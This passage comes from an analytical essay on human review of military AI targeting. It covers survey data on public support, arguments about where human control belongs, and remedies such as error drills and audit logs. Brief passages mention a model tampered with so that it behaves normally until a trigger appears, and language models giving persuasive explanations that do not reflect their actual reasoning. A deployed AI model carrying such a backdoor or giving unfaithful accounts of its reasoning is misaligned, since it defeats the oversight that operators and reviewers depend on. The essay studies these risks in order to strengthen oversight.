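Suppliers gain some protection from blame when a person makes the final decision, because they can describe a wrong strike as the customer's mistake. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence. Suppliers also benefit from selling products that count as decision support, because the rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to those products.

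Rules on human judgment appeal to commanders because a headquarters can process hundreds of targets a day and still show that a qualified officer approved each one. But commanders also take on a risk, because the Pentagon's assurance that they "remain in charge of every decision" makes it harder for them to blame the software.

These people may all be sincere, but they have little immediate reason to measure what share of errors the reviewers catch. A promise of human review is much easier to defend when nobody knows that figure than after an audit puts it at, say, 30%.

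### What nine publics accept

In January 2026, the month before the war with Iran, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people what they thought of military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

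| Researchers' category | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identify potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Suggest attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

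People in every country were more favourable to the non-lethal uses, and the weapon that acts without human intervention had the least support in all of them. Average support for this weapon was still above 4, the middle of the scale, in eight of the nine countries. In the United Kingdom it was 3.89. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so views differed far more among people within a country than from one country to another.

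Beliefs about AI in general were the best predictor of support for its military uses. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses as a whole (−0.01), though it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous weapon. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive. They may have thought that their own country should have the technology if it is dangerous, but the survey could not test that.

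If people judge military AI partly by the AI they use at home, they are relying on weak evidence about human control, because a good experience with a chatbot does not show how often an intelligence officer notices a wrong target. The results also suggest that promising a human decision is politically useful because it removes the feature that people everywhere like least. It leaves in place software that proposes targets, which people broadly accept and the directive does not cover.

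The survey can't show that the promise itself raises approval, because Jungherr and colleagues did not randomly vary whether a person made the decision, and their six uses differ in many other ways. The two "human in the loop" descriptions also don't mention a human. An experiment could describe the same air strike to three groups, telling the first that software chose the target, the second that an officer also approved it, and the third that the officer approved it in 20 seconds using only the software's own data. Suppose that 40% of the first group, 60% of the second and 45% of the third approved of the strike. Mentioning an officer would have raised approval by 20 points, 15 of which depended on an assumption about what the officer did.

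### The case for requiring a human decision

People do catch errors. Officers dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, and somebody stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. A reviewer who catches three errors in ten prevents deaths, provided that she introduces fewer mistakes than she catches. Evidence that human review is weaker than claimed is a reason to describe it accurately and improve it, but not necessarily to abolish it.

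Requiring a human decision also makes someone answerable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules for accidents with autonomous systems, just as they have for ships that run aground. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people who use such systems should think of themselves as handlers. The handler of a working dog can't predict every move it makes but is still responsible for what happens when she uses it.

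Responsibility may also improve the checking, but it had no significant effect when Mosier imposed it on pilots from outside. Naming an officer on a form might therefore achieve little unless she also has the time and information to make the decision herself. Without those, the rule would determine in advance who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over.

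Some people think it violates human dignity for a machine to decide that somebody should die, so they want a human to decide. Evidence about automation bias can't refute this argument, since it would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. But anyone who accepts it should also be dissatisfied with a 20-second approval, because the argument requires a person to actually judge whether the victim should die.

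### Control before the attack

Santoro thinks that the last moment is the worst time for human control, and that people make their most important judgments when they design a system. He imagines a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Any white van might carry explosives or a family. A force that fires on suspicion will kill civilians, but waiting for certainty means missing some attackers. He argues that how to balance those errors is a matter for doctrine and political leaders, and that a frightened soldier should not have to settle it under fire.

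The balance can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that the van is hostile, C the harm of hitting a civilian van, and M the harm of letting an attacker through. Striking does less expected harm than waiting only if

p × M > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + M).

If leaders decide that hitting civilians is four times as bad as missing an attacker, nobody should fire unless the probability that the target is an attacker is at least 80%. If they consider the two equally bad, the threshold falls to 50%. Leaders can debate the ratio in advance, and a system can apply the resulting threshold more consistently than many tired people would.

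Even if C and M are set beforehand, p must still be estimated when the decision is made. A soldier who sees children climb out of the van knows something that the software may not. Santoro's argument is strongest for the case he specifies, an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and much weaker when the operator has a separate source of information.

He also answers the objection that war is too unpredictable for a model. He asks why one stressed person would do better in a situation too strange for a system trained on extensive data. Sometimes neither would, and then the best response may be to hold fire. Designers would have to give the system that option, because software that must label every van will also label those unlike any in its training data.

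Under his proposal, operators would still watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a sudden change in the kinds of target it engages. That seems more realistic than second-guessing every decision, but it would catch some failures better than others. If the share of vans that the software classifies as hostile doubles overnight, an alert operator can stop the system. But one school mistakenly included among 1,000 valid targets would not change the overall pattern, so an operator watching for such changes would miss it.

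Testing also has limits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, and it can survive the usual safety measures. Such a flaw would pass careful design reviews and first appear in use, when only the people on duty could stop it.

The Pentagon is also trying to shorten the early stage of control. In late September 2026, Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a significant change creates new risk. An approver who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force.

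Much of this is sensible. Drones are killing soldiers now, duplicate paperwork protects nobody, and the memo leaves the rules for using the weapons unchanged. It also says that a system succeeds only when trained people can use it lawfully and safely. But if refusing requires a signed explanation and approving takes less work, a busy official has a reason to approve. Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and complained that war was changing "faster than the process to support it", according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). If a force moves judgment from the battlefield to the review process and then speeds up the review, it could end up with less judgment in both.

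### Weapons without live human control

Davidovic goes further than Santoro and questions whether a live decision is morally necessary. In an American programme called CODE, one person supervises a group of drones. The operator draws a box on a map for them to search, confirms each target they find and accepts the plan of attack. Davidovic asks what the steps after drawing the box add. An operator might identify one man by his uniform, his rocket launcher and his approach to a base, or might tell a defence system to engage anyone in the area who fits that description. She sees no significant moral difference between the two if the information is equally good. As with air defence, she would keep a person confirming each target only if the system works better that way.

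Her condition about equally good information is hard to meet. An operator who confirms a target sees its current state, while a description written an hour earlier can't account for a man who has since dropped his weapon and raised his hands. This delay matters far more when the targets are people in a town than when the target is a missile flying at a ship. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches an area for enemy radars and destroys them, is an easier case than most because few civilians own radars, but Davidovic notes concerns that it can't assess who is standing nearby.

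Wood's account of trust helps explain why "works better" must be defined carefully here. A system can be very reliable at finding and hitting vehicles while taking no account of civilians beside them. One designed to hold back would strike less often and score lower for reliability, but might be the more ethical weapon. Anyone comparing a weapon with and without live human control would have to count civilians killed and attacks wrongly called off, as well as targets hit.

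Davidovic's position is hard to fault in principle, because nobody should insist on a human check that makes civilians less safe. Kahn adds that mandatory human control has never been standard when people delegate work to machines. In practice, Davidovic's position depends on test results that outsiders don't have. Until a government publishes them, the claim that a weapon is safer without a person deserves as much suspicion as the claim that human control makes it safe.

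### Which remedies match which cause

| Remedy | Cause of overconfidence it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the system's typical mistakes | Operators don't know when to doubt it | Some experimental support, for one kind of error |
| Error-detection drills | Commanders don't know how much their reviewers catch | Sound reasoning, but no known trial in a military command |
| Independent data | Reviewers and software share the same mistake | Strong historical cases, no controlled trial |
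| Audit logs | Nobody finds out what reviewers did or missed | Useful to investigators, unproven as prevention |
| Minimum review times | Volume and haste empty the review | Indirect and weak |

**Training** has the best experimental evidence, but there is little of it. Training reduced one kind of error among the students in Skitka's experiment, and the West Point results can't show whether training was the cause. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose training commanders and technical staff. This makes sense because training a reviewer does not correct a commander's belief that the reviewer catches every error. Since skills fade with disuse, training should probably include regular practice without the software.

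**Drills with planted errors** would give commanders a number in place of an impression. They could then use it to limit the pace. If a command sets a ceiling of T wrong approvals a week, its software is wrong at a rate e and its reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the most recommendations it can process is

N = T / (e × (1 − c)).

If 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, a ceiling of seven wrong approvals a week limits the system to 1,400 recommendations a week. If a drill shows that reviewers catch only 30%, the limit drops to 200. A commander who still wants 1,400 would have to improve the software or the reviewing, or openly accept 49 wrong approvals a week. The true limit could be even lower if reviewers are more careful in drills than in real operations.

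**Independent data** can expose errors that care alone would not reveal. The main evidence for this is the contrast between November 1979 and Minab. Independent data should also help against sabotage, because an adversary who feeds false sensor data into one system would have to deceive the second source as well. It costs money and takes time, and two sources can be treated as independent only if somebody has traced where each gets its information. For a targeting list, a good start would be to have a person who has not seen the database label examine a recent photograph.

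**Audit logs** are most useful if somebody reads them before an accident. Checking a weekly sample could reveal that reviewers never open the satellite image, or that one officer has approved 400 targets in a row. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the software to keep a readable record of its reasoning. They specify that this record must be faithful, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A log of what the reviewer looked at avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's explanation.

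**Minimum review times** would at least rule out 20-second approvals. The pathology experiment found only a small effect of time pressure, which is limited support for a military rule. A minimum also requires enough staff and a second source for operators to check. If staff are short, targets will pile up and commanders will ask for exemptions. Still, a minimum time would be easier to enforce than the requirement Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, that operators review each target "carefully". An inspector would find "carefully" as hard to apply as "appropriate".

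The Pentagon would have a reason to try all five if, as Green proposes, an agency had to show that human oversight works before relying on it. For a targeting system, that could mean publishing the error rate, the reviewers' measured catch rate and the planned number of targets a day, at least to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces. The Pentagon would reasonably keep some of those figures from its enemies. It would have to measure them again whenever it updated the software or raised the pace of targeting, because the catch rate in a quiet month is a poor predictor of the rate on the first day of a war.
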